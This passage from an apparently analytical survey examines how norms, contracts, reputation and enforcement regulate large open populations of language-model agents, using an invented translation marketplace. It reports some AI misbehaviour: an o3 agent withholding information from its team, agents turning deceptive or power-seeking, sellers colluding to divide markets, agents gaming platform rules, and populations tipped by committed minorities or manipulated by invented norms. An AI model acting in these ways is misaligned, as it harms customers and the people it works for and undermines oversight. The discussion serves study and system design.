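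Turnover among agents matters more the longer their agreements have to last. An agreement for a one-hour translation will seldom lose a party, and software can easily renegotiate simple terms. An agreement covering every notice for the next year is more likely to lose one, although the agents can attach it to a role so that it binds whoever fills that role. The harder problem is that a replacement has no history with its new partners, so with 50 newcomers a day, agents must constantly decide whether to rely on strangers.

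Piatti and colleagues tried a version of this in GovSim. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to work out how to share the resource. A fifth agent then joined. It knew nothing of their earlier discussions and had instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large share at first, then took less after talking with the others.

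This only weakly supports the argument from turnover. The newcomer was also selfish, so we cannot tell whether its newness or its selfishness reduced survival, and the reduction was only three runs out of 15.

Agents that will never meet again also lose one reason to keep their agreements. In another invented example, B can save 4 by skipping a terminology check, but A will stop using B if it finds out. If B expects future work from A worth 10, B is better off doing the check. If there is only a 1% chance that A would ever offer that work, B's expected loss is only 0.1, so it gains by skipping the check.

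*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games of this kind. When the models played once, with no arrangement to support cooperation, all six consistently chose not to cooperate. Repeated play increased cooperation, but far less when partners varied.

Contracts and mediation worked best. A contract set payments between the players based on what each did. In mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, and everyone knew the third party's plan in advance. In a simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, cooperation also became more common as the population adapted towards higher payoffs. Willis and colleagues had found that it became less common among agents without such arrangements.

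These results count against a broad version of the claim, since they show that formal agreements can produce cooperation among self-interested agents. But the games had only two or three players, and their rules guaranteed that the contracts would take effect. In an open system, someone has to provide that guarantee.

Agents with different owners may also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the teams studied by Cemri and colleagues shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Other failures arise only when agents have separate owners or private information, and an act that is faithful to one owner can be a failure for another. For instance, B might hide a delay from A because B's owner wants to keep staffing problems secret. The figures from Cemri and colleagues therefore probably leave out some of the problems that matter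 most in an open marketplace.

### Whether hierarchy is enough

Hierarchy is a good reply to the argument from number. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 team leaders, who report to ten managers under one head. These 1,111 agents form 616,605 pairs but need only 1,110 reporting links. If two workers want to edit the glossary at once, their team leader or a manager can decide.

With fewer links, some requests must pass through longer chains of agents. A request from a worker in one branch may need six handovers to reach a worker in another, three up and three down. If each handover preserves the request with probability 0.95, the probability that all six do is about 0.74, compared with 0.95 for a direct request. The head can also become a bottleneck, as Kim and colleagues note of orchestrators.

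A hierarchy can also deal with outsiders if all the agents work under the same manager. A manager in charge of the server could forbid the extra copies that made all 20 agents worse off, though it would have no authority over an agent that uses the server but belongs to another organisation.

A hierarchy can work without norms if one builder controls all the agents, because the builder can program each worker to obey its leader. Independently built agents need a reason to accept a leader's authority. Each could agree to do so when it joins, but if all current and future members must accept the same terms, these agreements amount to a norm that each agent has explicitly accepted.

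### What prices can and cannot do

Prices let agents adjust to one another without negotiating or knowing about each other. If many clients need Italian translations this afternoon, the price rises. Clients with less urgent notices wait, and agents that know Italian have a reason to put other work aside. None of them needs to know why demand rose. Prices are an even better reply to the argument from number than hierarchy is, since an agent can respond to one price instead of consulting hundreds of other agents.

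Ordinary prices don't solve the shared server problem, because the partners in a deal don't pay for the harm they do to others. Each deal gives them a total gain of 6 and the other 18 agents a total loss of 9. If the server charged 9 for running the extra copies, no pair would want the deal, and every agent would be 1.5 better off than without the charge. But somebody has to estimate the harm, set the charge and have the authority to collect it.

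A charge of this sort needs no norm if the server refuses to run unpaid jobs, because agents can break a norm but cannot make the server run an unpaid job. But if a pair of agents can avoid the charge by spreading its jobs over several accounts, the charge works only when agents follow a rule against doing this, or when somebody detects and punishes those that don't. The market as a whole also needs technical controls or rules to assure agents that others will pay for what they receive and deliver what they have sold.

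Prices can also cause problems. In a hypothetical scenario about energy markets, Darius and colleagues describe how trading agents might imitate one another until the market becomes unstable, or begin to collude without communicating. The scenario shows why a market's overall behaviour is not guaranteed to stay within acceptable bounds.

### What reputation needs

Reputation is the most direct reply to the arguments about turnover and strangers. In the example of the skipped check, A alone can do little to penalize B. But if B would lose more than 4 in business from other clients after a bad rating, it does better to make the check, even if it never meets A again.

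*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that a reputation system kept cooperation among language-model agents from collapsing. The paper presents reputation as a lightweight and scalable substitute for direct monitoring or formal enforcement. However, Tewolde and colleagues found contracts and mediation more effective.

High turnover makes reputation harder to use. In the invented marketplace, 50 agents a day arrive with no record. If clients refuse to deal with them, honest newcomers can't get started, but if clients accept them freely, a dishonest agent can cheat, leave and return under another name. A deposit or a verified identity would discourage this, but the marketplace would have to require one from everybody.

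Reputation can begin without norms, because it is in a client's own interest to avoid a translator that cheated it. It becomes useful to strangers only when clients report what happened. An honest report takes a client's time but mainly benefits other clients, some of which may be its competitors. Tewolde and colleagues discuss the related problem of "second-order free riders", which cooperate themselves but leave the burden of punishing cheats to others. Knowing about a player's past partners can help others distinguish a player that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat.

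Clients must also have similar ideas of what deserves a bad rating. If one client marks B down for being late and another for refusing a job, a third can't tell from the average whether B's translations are safe to publish. A common standard for ratings is close to a norm, and *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* describes reputation systems as "evoking social norms".

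Even accurate ratings may do nothing to protect agents outside a deal. On the shared server, clients might give their highest ratings to partners that deliver fastest by running extra copies, which would reward behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. Reputation would discourage this behaviour only if clients had a reason to consider harm to agents outside the deal when rating their partners.

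## Adding norms and getting agents to adopt them

On the shared server, all pairs of agents could keep their agreements and still leave everybody worse off. A norm against running extra copies would apply to every agent that uses the server, including agents that have never agreed to anything with one another. A norm can also apply to a role, such as translating safety notices, so that an agent that takes up this work tomorrow is bound from its first job without negotiating with each client. Norms can also protect people outside a deal, such as the Italian readers, who have no agreement with agent B. A client that knows the norm can form some expectation of a translator it has never dealt with.

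### The parts of a norm

Lopez y Lopez describes a norm by seven parts. For translators of safety notices, they might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Addressees | Every agent in the marketplace that has the role of translator |
| Beneficiaries | The client and the readers of the notice |
| Required goals | The translation contains every warning in the original, and a second agent has checked it |
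| Context | The translator has accepted a safety notice |
| Exceptions | The hazard is immediate and no checker is available |
| Punishments | The translator gets no safety notices for 30 days |
| Rewards | The marketplace recommends the translator for safety work |

A norm must specify only its addressees, the required goals and the context. Lopez y Lopez uses the term "social code" for a norm with no punishments or rewards, such as the one against dropping litter in the street. In the thesis, private deals also count as norms, such as when one friend buys the cinema tickets and the other pays for dinner. An agent that can reason about norms in this form can therefore reason about its agreements in the same way.

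Each addressee works with its own copy of the norm, so one translator can fulfill it while another breaks it. If a large system had only a single shared copy, it would be unclear whether the norm had been fulfilled when 900 translators had complied and 100 had not.

The norm requires results and leaves the means to the translator, as open delegation does. In Lopez y Lopez's account, an action is forbidden in the norm's context if its effects hinder a required goal. Cutting the warning for people with asthma would therefore be forbidden, even without a rule about asthma. To apply this test, the translator has to work out how each action would affect the required goals. Lopez y Lopez concedes that deciding whether one state of the world follows from another is computationally intractable, and assumes that the agents can do it. A language model can often make a reasonable guess, but it may be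 wrong.

The norm gives outsiders only limited protection. In the thesis, a beneficiary has the power to claim the benefit of a norm only if it is a member of the system and someone there has a duty to punish violations. Italian readers are not members of the marketplace, so although the norm may exist for their sake, an agent inside has to notice the missing warning and act on it.

### What a delegator no longer has to know

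Suppose A wants a translator it has never met to have the notice checked. To bargain or threaten, A would have to know the translator's goals and how much each matters. To claim the check under the norm, A needs to know only that:

- the translator belongs to the marketplace and is an addressee of the norm;
- A is a beneficiary;
- the check is one of the required goals;
- somebody has a duty to punish translators that break the norm.

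None of this concerns the translator's motives, and A can look it all up if the marketplace publishes its rules and a register of roles. Otherwise, a client that uses 200 translators in a year would have to guess what each one wants and revise those guesses whenever a translator's workload changed. Looking up rules and roles saves the most work when many of the translators are newcomers.

Lopez y Lopez goes a little too far in contrasting norms with every kind of personal influence. By the thesis's own definitions, an agent can ask a friend for a favour knowing only that the friend belongs to its circle and can do the work. The argument still holds for strangers, where it matters most, because they are outside that circle.

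A more serious limit, which the thesis accepts, is that the translator can ignore the norm or leave the marketplace. To estimate whether it will get what the norm entitles it to claim, A needs evidence of how translators behave. If the marketplace reports that 95% of last month's safety translations were checked, A can start with a 0.95 probability that a translator it knows nothing about will comply. This takes far less work than studying each translator's motives, but it is only an average, and a translator with two urgent jobs this afternoon may be much less likely to comply.

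### From recognising a norm to acting on it

In Conte and Castelfranchi's view, an autonomous agent follows a norm by first recognising it, then accepting it, and then forming a goal to comply. They developed this account with the computer scientist Frank Dignum in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998).

To recognise a norm, an agent must come to believe that the norm exists and applies to it. Suppose B receives the message "All safety notices need a second check". This could be a norm, advice or an attempt by a checker to get more work. In Lopez y Lopez's summary of this research, an agent should reject a supposed norm if the issuer has no authority, if the issuer's authority does not cover the subject or the agent, if the circumstances are wrong, or if the issuer is serving its own interest rather than the group's.

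Lopez y Lopez objects to the test of the issuer's motives. A businessman may issue rules purely to make a profit, and employees will still adopt them as long as they want to stay. The objection seems right about whether a rule can bind an agent. But the test is still useful as a warning, because B has more reason to ask for proof of authority when the sender would profit from the rule.

Recognising a norm does not by itself give B a reason to comply. Conte and Castelfranchi argue that an autonomous agent accepts a norm only if it sees compliance as a way to achieve one of its own goals. In this sense, norms depend on goal adoption. The goals a norm requires are at first someone else's, and Lopez y Lopez argues that an agent adopts them for the same reasons as other goals it adopts, such as owing a favour or respecting authority. In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*,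 Castelfranchi (2013) also links adherence to norms with a generalised form of goal adoption, and opposes reducing norms to sanctions, incentives and utility.

*Artificial social intelligence* (Conte, 1999) gives one possible reason for agents to accept norms. Agents that trade in a market compete with one another, but they all want the market to survive. Conte calls the market's survival an intrinsically collective goal, meaning one that each member depends on all the others to achieve.

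This explains why B would want a norm that keeps clients' confidence in the marketplace, but much less well why B would comply. With 1,000 translators, the marketplace will almost certainly survive if B alone skips its checks, so B can want the norm to be in force and still prefer to break it. Conte's claim that the result depends on each member is more convincing for a small team, where one agent's failure is enough to ruin the work.

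An agent that has accepted a norm may still not act on it. In the thesis, B adopts the marketplace's norms when it joins, but it decides whether to comply with each notice when the notice arrives, and by then other goals may be more pressing. If B decides to comply, it adds the required goals to its own and drops any goals they hinder. For example, if the check will take an hour, B may have to give up finishing another client's brochure today.

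Breaking a norm can be the right decision. Lopez y Lopez describes a robot lawnmower whose norms require it to keep away from lakes to avoid damaging itself. It should still veer towards a lake if that is the only way to avoid hitting a child.

A designer can use the three steps to find out why a norm is failing. If translators have not heard of the norm, the marketplace should publish it more clearly. Clearer publication won't help if translators know the norm but see no reason to follow it. If they accept it but keep missing the check because deadlines are short, longer deadlines or more checkers may solve the problem.

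### Building the rules in

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a different approach, "social laws", in which a designer decides in advance which actions agents may take in which situations and builds the restrictions into the agents. It is as if every car were unable to drive on the wrong side of the road. A good social law prevents clashes but still lets each agent reach its goals. For the safety notice, the designer could make it impossible for a translator to submit a text without a checker's signature. Since the agent cannot break such a law, it is strictly speaking a constraint, not a norm.

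An agent can obey the law without having any beliefs about it. Conte accepts that conventions built in this way require no social intelligence, but points out that they reduce the agents' autonomy. To keep that autonomy, agents must be able to represent a convention, reason about it and decide whether to accept or violate it.

The loss of autonomy matters most in cases the designer did not foresee. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of a man who breaks the speed limit to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth. Everybody accepts this, but a car that could not exceed the limit would prevent it. Similarly, a translator that cannot submit an unchecked text will hold back an urgent warning when every checker is offline, unless the designer thought of that exception.

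The two approaches also divide the work differently between the designer and the agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved in 1992 that finding a useful social law is NP-complete in general, so the designer's task can become very hard in a large system. Once the designer has found such a law, the agents can follow it with almost no effort. Agents that adopt norms have to do much of the work themselves, every time. If 1,000 translators each do 20 jobs a day under 50 norms, they have to consider a million combinations of job and norm a day. They can save effort by first testing which norms apply in the current context. If only three apply to a typical job, they still have to think through 60,000 combinations a day.

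Having many norms also complicates the decision to join a system. In the thesis, an agent compares the most important goal membership would serve with the most important goal its duties would hinder. Suppose the marketplace helps B with a goal worth 5 and has 20 norms, each of which hinders a different goal worth 3. B joins because 5 is greater than 3, even though the norms together hinder goals worth 60. Lopez y Lopez mentions adding up the values as an alternative, which would be better here if the 20 goals are really separate.

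Rules built into agents are hard to maintain when they change often. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes software that schedules vaccinations during a pandemic. A new variant of the virus can change who is eligible, and new safety data can change which vaccine a patient should get. If developers have built these rules into their agents, every developer must update their agents after each change. Until they all finish, some agents will apply the old rule and others the new one.

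Agents that can read norms need only the text of a new norm, but they have to interpret it. In the same scenario, a patient registered in one country wants a vaccination in another, so the agents may have to combine several policies and resolve contradictions between them. Two agents could do this differently and each conclude that it had complied. Kampik and colleagues found that web-based agent systems did not yet treat norms as something for agents to represent and reason about in their own right.

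A designer can combine both approaches. It makes sense to build in the few rules that hardly ever change and would be disastrous to break, such as a ban on publishing under another agent's name. Rules with many exceptions are better left as norms, as long as the agents can interpret them well enough.

### How norms reach language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents use both approaches, often without clearly separating them. These agents can acquire norms from training, written instructions or the rules of the platform they work on.

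In training, developers reward a model for responses that fit the conduct they want. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, mention "forward alignment", which uses feedback about human values to shape a model's behaviour before deployment. Like a social law, a trained norm comes from the designer and is in place before the agent interacts with others. But training only makes an unwanted action less likely, and the agent can still take it. Nor can a person read or edit the norm as a separate entry, because what a model has learned is spread over billions of numerical weights.

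Dignum and Dignum doubt that models can learn norms well from data alone. They argue that people reveal the values behind a norm mostly when they have a good reason to break it, and that such cases are rare and varied. They add that the data come mainly from Western societies, whose values other societies may not share. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and the paper does not test it.

Their one practical example is less convincing. They report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about fat people but told one about tall people, and take this as a sign that norms added by hand have only a limited effect. But fat people face more prejudice than tall people, so many people would draw the same distinction, and the model may have applied the norm as its developers intended.

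Written instructions are much easier to change. The operator can put the translators' norm into the text that the model receives at the start of each job, but it doesn't last beyond that session. Bădică and colleagues explain that if a user tells a model who the new head of a company is, the model can use this during that session but not in the next user's. Changing the model itself takes further training, which they describe as costly and complex. Their example concerns facts, but the same should be true of norms. An operator must therefore supply the norm every time or have the agent look it up in a stored rulebook.

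Norms are also harder to recognize when they arrive as instructions, because a language-model agent receives its operator's norms, its client's request and other agents' messages all as text. If a checker writes "The marketplace now requires two checks", B has to judge whether the checker speaks for the marketplace. An agent that treats every firmly worded sentence as a norm would be easy to exploit.

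Platform rules can apply to agents regardless of who built them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, consider such rules one of four properties that make a population of agents a society. The rules determine which actions agents may take, what they can see, how to resolve conflicts and what happens after a violation. On this view, agents that meet on the open internet without shared rules are not a society, however often they interact.

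Some platform rules work like social laws because the software blocks the forbidden action. These rules don't depend on how well a model reads, but agents may find ways around them. Lee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a turn-taking rule that works with a few agents, but with many, the agents might learn to flood the channel with messages to get ahead of one another. They also warn that very strict rules could suppress the autonomy that makes such a system worth having.

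Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent, whose goals and plans are explicit, and using a language model only for particular parts of the work. An ordinary program could then make sure that every safety notice has a checker's approval, while the model does the translation. The program could check for approval reliably because approval is easy to test. But checking that the Italian text contains every warning requires understanding both texts, so the program would have to use a model again.

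### How well language-model agents follow norms

Qu and colleagues found that a written limit made only a small difference once they varied the scenarios, while the product that asks before continuing overstepped far less than the others. These results favour building the most important safeguards into the software instead of relying on written rules alone.

Agents also break instructions they have certainly received. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about this, but the complaints don't show whether the agent lost track of the instruction during a long task or put finishing the task first. In Conte and Castelfranchi's terms, the first would be a failure to keep the norm in mind and the second a failure to act on it, and they call for different remedies.

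The experiment by Yadav and colleagues comes closer to separating the steps. In it, OpenAI's o3 withheld information that its team needed. The model had probably recognised the instruction to cooperate without accepting it as a reason to help each time, though the experiment did not measure this directly.

These were instructions from a user or an experimenter, and agents might respond differently to a norm that applies to a whole population. Lee and colleagues cite research in which agents became deceptive or sought power when their objectives conflicted with the ethical norms they had been given. They also cite work in which language-model agents developed shared conventions just by interacting, and competing sellers divided up a market without being told to. Agents can evidently settle on common rules, but those rules may benefit the agents and harm their customers. The study of conventions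 tested a simple case, with two possible conventions and agents that were otherwise alike.

A marketplace could test its own translators more directly. To measure recognition, it could first ask each agent which rules apply to a given job. It could then assign the job twice, once with plenty of time and once with a deadline that makes the check inconvenient. Suppose that, out of 100 agents, 98 name the right norm, 95 comply when they have time and 60 comply under the deadline. Rewording the norm would then achieve very little, because nearly all the agents already understand it.

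Two further versions would catch agents that comply too readily. In one, the hazard is immediate and no checker is available, so the exception applies and a good translator should deliver the text at once. In the other, a checker that wants the work, rather than the marketplace, demands the second check. An agent that passes every ordinary test but fails both of these has learned to obey sentences that look like norms, so anyone who can send it a message can invent a norm it will follow.

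## Enforcing and revising norms as agents and conditions change

A marketplace can publish one norm for 1,000 translators as easily as for ten, but enforcing it takes more work as the marketplace grows. For norms to provide the scalable regulation that agreements lack, the work of finding and discouraging violations must stay manageable with ten times as many agents. The marketplace must also update the norm as the agents and their work change.

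### Preventing violations and deterring them

In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of enforcement. Regimented enforcement makes violations impossible, as built-in social laws do, while regulated enforcement lets agents break the norm but attaches consequences. The marketplace could use regimented enforcement for the second check on safety notices by blocking any text without a checker's signature. It could instead use regulated enforcement by accepting every notice, inspecting some later and suspending translators that skipped the check.

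Regimentation works well when software can recognise the violation. However, a checker's signature doesn't prove that it read the text, so a translator whose checker is willing to sign without reading could satisfy the software and still defeat the norm. In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017) add that it may not always be possible to prevent harmful actions.

If the marketplace can't prevent a violation, it can try to make it unprofitable. Suppose a translator gains 10 by skipping the check and loses 40 if the marketplace catches it. With d as the probability of detection, the expected value of skipping is

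10 − 40d

This is negative only if d is greater than 0.25, so the marketplace must catch more than a quarter of violations.

Raising the sanction to 100 would lower the required detection rate to 10%, and announcing a larger penalty is easier than inspecting more often. But an agent can't lose more than it has at stake. If a translator can forfeit a deposit of 20 and return under a new name, a sanction of 100 deters no better than one of 20, and the detection rate must exceed 50%.

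Sanctioning honest translators by mistake also weakens deterrence. Suppose this happens with probability f. Complying then has an expected value of −40f, and a translator does better by complying only if d − f is greater than 0.25. If the marketplace wrongly sanctions 10% of honest translators, it must catch more than 35% of violators.

These calculations assume the translator makes them too. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier agent design that weighs the cost of a violation against the chance of detection. A language-model agent might instead skip the check because it lost track of the norm during a long job. A larger sanction would then help only if it led the owner to repair or replace the agent.

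### Who pays for detection

If 1,000 translators each do 20 jobs a day, the marketplace handles 20,000 jobs a day. Suppose each inspection costs 2, and inspections detect 80% of the violations in the jobs inspected. To detect 25% of all violations, the marketplace must inspect a random 31.25% of jobs. That is 6,250 inspections a day at a total cost of 12,500, or about 0.63 per job handled. With ten times as many jobs, the total cost is ten times higher, but the cost per job is the same.

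This is the best argument that norms scale. When every pair of agents has to negotiate, each agent's work grows with the number of agents, whereas random inspection adds the same small amount to each job however many agents there are. But the argument depends on cheap inspections. If an inspector has to read both texts closely and charges 15, inspection costs about 4.69 per job, nearly the whole fee for a notice that pays 5.

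Fines are a poor way to pay for inspection, because if they deter nearly everybody from breaking the norm, they bring in almost no money. The marketplace could charge a fee on every job, although some clients might trade elsewhere to avoid it. It could also leave inspection to the clients, but they would probably inspect too little, since most of the benefit would go to other clients.

Enforcers also need a reason to do their work. Yan and colleagues developed a programming language in which designers can write sanctions separately from norms, and they illustrate it with two agents. Alice must complete a task within three seconds or owe a fine, unless it is in an emergency. If Alice owes the fine, Bob must apply it within two seconds or be removed from the system. This gives Bob a reason to act, but something must still notice if Bob fails and remove Bob. A designer can end this chain of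 enforcers only with a step that runs automatically or with an enforcer that everyone is willing to trust.

### Simulations with perfect detection

Lopez y Lopez simulated societies in which detection was perfect and free, so every violation led to the punishment that the norm prescribed and every reward was paid. There were four kinds of agent:

- Social agents follow every norm.
- Rebellious agents follow none.
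- Selfish agents follow a norm only if avoiding the punishment or gaining the reward serves their goals.
- Social-selfish agents follow any norm that doesn't conflict with their goals, and treat the others as selfish agents do.

Four societies had only one kind of agent. Six had two kinds, in proportions of 25 to 75, 50 to 50 and 75 to 25. Lopez y Lopez tested each society with conflicts between norms and goals set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran each test for 500 steps. In each step, an agent had at most three goals and ten norms to consider.

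For each agent, the simulation measured the share of goals the agent satisfied, the share of its norms it followed, and the share of norms for its benefit that other agents followed. The average share of norms followed across all agents measured how effective the norms were.

Among societies with only one kind of agent, the rebellious society satisfied the fewest goals, because nobody did anything for anyone else. Social and social-selfish agents both did better than selfish ones, and social-selfish agents also followed more norms than selfish ones.

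Mixing the agents in one society reversed part of this ranking. Rebellious agents always satisfied more of their goals than the other agents in their society, since they benefited from the others' compliance and gave nothing in return. Selfish agents also did better than the social agents in their society. Both kinds did better when a larger share of the population was social. Lopez y Lopez concluded that no strategy is best in general, because a strategy's success depends on the other agents in the society.

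Rebels did surprisingly well given that they were always punished. The likely reason is that the program picked punishments at random from the same pool as the agents' goals, so many punishments probably hindered nothing the offender wanted at the time. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was 100%, but the sanction was often close to zero. A marketplace that suspends a translator from safety work has the same problem if the translator has plenty of other work.

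The agents also could not change their strategy or leave. Lopez y Lopez suggests that exploited agents might emigrate, which would leave the rebels with fewer agents to exploit, but the experiments did not include this. A statistical test compared runs of 500 and 800 steps to check that the runs were long enough. It did not test whether the differences between strategies could be due to chance.

### Agents that correct one another

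In the 2000 paper on social order, Castelfranchi argued that formal norms imposed from above cannot by themselves keep order in an open system. Computer scientists had tried to secure order through rigid rules, restrictive infrastructure and security devices. Castelfranchi wanted to keep these but thought agents must also watch and correct one another without central direction. For example, a client that sees that a notice lacks a warning can ask for a correction at once, even if no rule covers that warning and no inspector will see the notice.

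Castelfranchi cited experiments by Gal Kaminka and Milind Tambe, published in 2000, on how much agents need to monitor their teammates. They studied simulated teams of helicopter pilots and football players. A monitor inferred from each agent's behaviour which plan it was carrying out, then looked for disagreements. If most pilots are waiting at a landmark and one is still flying, for instance, the team has probably lost its coordination.

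A central monitor had to observe every team member and use a complex algorithm, and even then it could avoid either missed failures or false alarms, but not both. When team members monitored each other, a simple algorithm found every teamwork failure without false alarms, even though the agents' knowledge was limited and uncertain. They needed to watch only certain key teammates.

This is good evidence that distributed monitoring can use fewer resources and be more accurate than central monitoring. But the agents belonged to one team, knew its plans and had no reason to hide what they were doing. Their failures were breakdowns in coordination, not attempts to cheat. In an open marketplace, a translator that skipped a check would try to hide it.

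Some violations are also invisible to any single agent. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a different weekday. An adversary then combined the answers and reconstructed the professor's weekly calendar in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the models. In every run, the professor's agent revealed the professor's free times and the names of events in the calendar. Each request looked reasonable by itself, and no agent saw all five conversations.

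Peer enforcement has other weaknesses. Clients may leave others to correct violations, especially if doing so could provoke retaliation. A competitor can make false accusations, which raises f in the deterrence condition. Peers may also disagree about what the norm requires and punish one another for honest differences. Decentralised enforcement therefore works best for violations that a partner can see and has a reason to correct, such as a missing warning, and less well for secret cooperation between a translator and its checker.

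### Revising norms while the system runs

A norm that is useful when the marketplace adopts it may be wasteful a year later. Suppose a faulty safety notice causes a loss of 200, and a check costs 15 and catches every fault. The check is worthwhile only if more than 7.5% of unchecked translations are faulty. If translators improve and the fault rate drops from 10% to 5%, each check costs 15 to prevent an average loss of 10, but the marketplace would still be suspending translators for skipping it.

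A norm can also lose its effect even if its text doesn't change. If half the checkers leave, for instance, translators may use the exception for immediate hazards so often that most urgent notices go out unchecked.

Haynes and colleagues hold that even an established norm needs periodic re-evaluation. A designer can't decide what to do from falling compliance alone, because it could mean that enforcement is weak or that the norm no longer makes sense.

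Yan and colleagues describe a model from earlier research that could help tell these apart. It divides enforcement into five jobs. A detector notices actions that a norm covers, and an evaluator decides whether they break it and which sanction fits. An executor applies the sanction. A controller watches whether the agent's behaviour improves, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions in light of what happened. The model keeps one record of the norms in force and another of past sanctions and their results.

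Suppose the controller finds that translators skip as many checks after a suspension as before. According to the records, most of the skipped checks were due after 17:00, when few checkers were working. A longer suspension would achieve little. The legislator could instead require translators to request a check earlier in the day, or the marketplace could pay more for evening checks.

Somebody must have the authority to make such a change. Haynes and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who found three defects in societies that rely on informal norms alone. People are uncertain what the norms require, nobody can change them deliberately, and enforcement is haphazard. Hart's remedy was three rules about rules:

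| Hart's rule | What it settles | Example in the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Which norms count as law | A signed public register of norms |
| Change | Who may alter them, and how | A committee that can amend the register |
| Adjudication | Who decides whether someone broke a norm, and how | A panel that hears a suspended translator's appeal |

Lopez y Lopez uses norms to give particular agents similar powers to legislate, punish or reward. Because these norms specify what each authority may do, other agents can also tell when an authority exceeds its powers.

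Changing a norm can itself cause violations. If a translator accepts a job at 11:00 and the marketplace adopts a stricter norm at noon, the translator should be able to finish under the old one. Giving each norm a version number and a starting time solves this fairly easily. A harder problem is that anyone who gains the power to revise norms can do more damage than a single violator. Software could reasonably be allowed to adjust the number of inspections automatically but be required to get human approval before removing a protection for readers.

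### Conventions that language-model agents form by themselves

Agents may also develop shared rules that no legislator wrote. The best evidence comes from conventions, regular ways of acting that help agents coordinate. Unlike norms, conventions impose no duty, and nobody punishes an agent for breaking one.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model, played a naming game. In each interaction, two random agents each chose one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

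With each of the four models tested, all the agents eventually chose the same letter, and this also happened in groups of up to 200 agents. The groups favoured some letters over others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference in their first choices.

The experiments with only two letters, Q and M, show how this can happen. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45% of cases. This difference could push the whole group towards M, even though a test of a single agent's first choice would have found no bias.

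Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established.

Critics objected that these results could not be distinguished from data leakage, because the models might be repeating what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cited the tipping points and the collective bias among agents with no initial bias. The collective bias is the better answer, because familiarity with the game would not obviously make a group prefer M. The vulnerability also matters to anyone who runs such agents, whatever its origin.

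Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of committed agents needed to replace each of eight words for emotions with each of the others. In groups built on a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of the population could move it from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

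An attacker may also be able to replace a convention by way of an intermediate one. Suppose replacing convention X with Z directly requires 50% of the agents. If moving from X to Y takes 15% and from Y to Z takes 20%, one group of 20% can make both changes in turn. Flint and colleagues found such cases, but fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention required less in total than the direct change.

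It also matters who talks to whom. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, using tables of choices taken from four models instead of querying the models each time. They tested committed minorities in populations of 10,000. In the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share needed to overturn a convention was:

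| Position of the committed agents | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| The best-connected agents | 3% |
| Random agents | 16% |
| The least-connected agents | 35% |

With the Llama model, 1 to 32 agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the weaker convention in six of nine word pairs.

A marketplace should therefore verify agents with many contacts especially carefully. Introducing a revised convention through these agents might also work well. Passaro and colleagues also found that limited contact can slow agreement. With four contacts per agent, populations based on the model QwQ-32B took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as when all agents could meet. With 16 contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

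These thresholds probably don't carry over directly to norms such as the second check. The agents in the experiments had no reason to prefer one word over another, and nobody enforced the established one. A group might more firmly defend a rule that protects its interests. It might also abandon a burdensome rule sooner, since each translator saves time by skipping the check. The experiments also used the same model for every ordinary agent in a group, while an open marketplace would have many different models.

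### When the rules that emerge are unfair

Darius and colleagues propose norms as a way to regulate agents at scale, but warn that norms which emerge among agents may be inefficient, unstable or unjust. Agents that don't conform may lose access to resources, and a norm that arises early by accident can persist.

Their main scenario is public welfare, where government agents check claims and investigate fraud while other agents act for the claimants. The problem starts with proxy discrimination, in which an agent judges people by a feature that stands in for something else, such as poverty. Other agents pick up the resulting signal, and it gradually becomes a shared assumption.

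Suppose a housing agent flags an applicant for possible fraud because of frequent changes of address. A health-insurance agent sees the flag and demands more documents, and the applicant misses the deadline. A third agent then counts the missed deadline as further evidence of fraud. The applicant now effectively has a social score that no agent meant to create, and may not know it exists.

Darius and colleagues present this as a possible future, not a prediction. To their knowledge, no welfare state yet uses interacting agents of this kind. They base the scenario partly on simpler automated systems that have already caused harm, especially the Dutch system SyRI. The convention experiments support one step in the argument. They show that a group can develop a bias that tests of its members' first choices miss, but not that agents would deny anybody a benefit.

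The experiments also give some reason to worry that unfair conventions could become entrenched. If no committed group can overturn an unfair convention, even a large number of well-behaved agents would not remove it. Someone outside the population would have to change the agents or override the result. Affected people would also need a way to appeal to someone with that power, because there would be no written rule they could ask to have amended.

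### Institutions proposed in 2026

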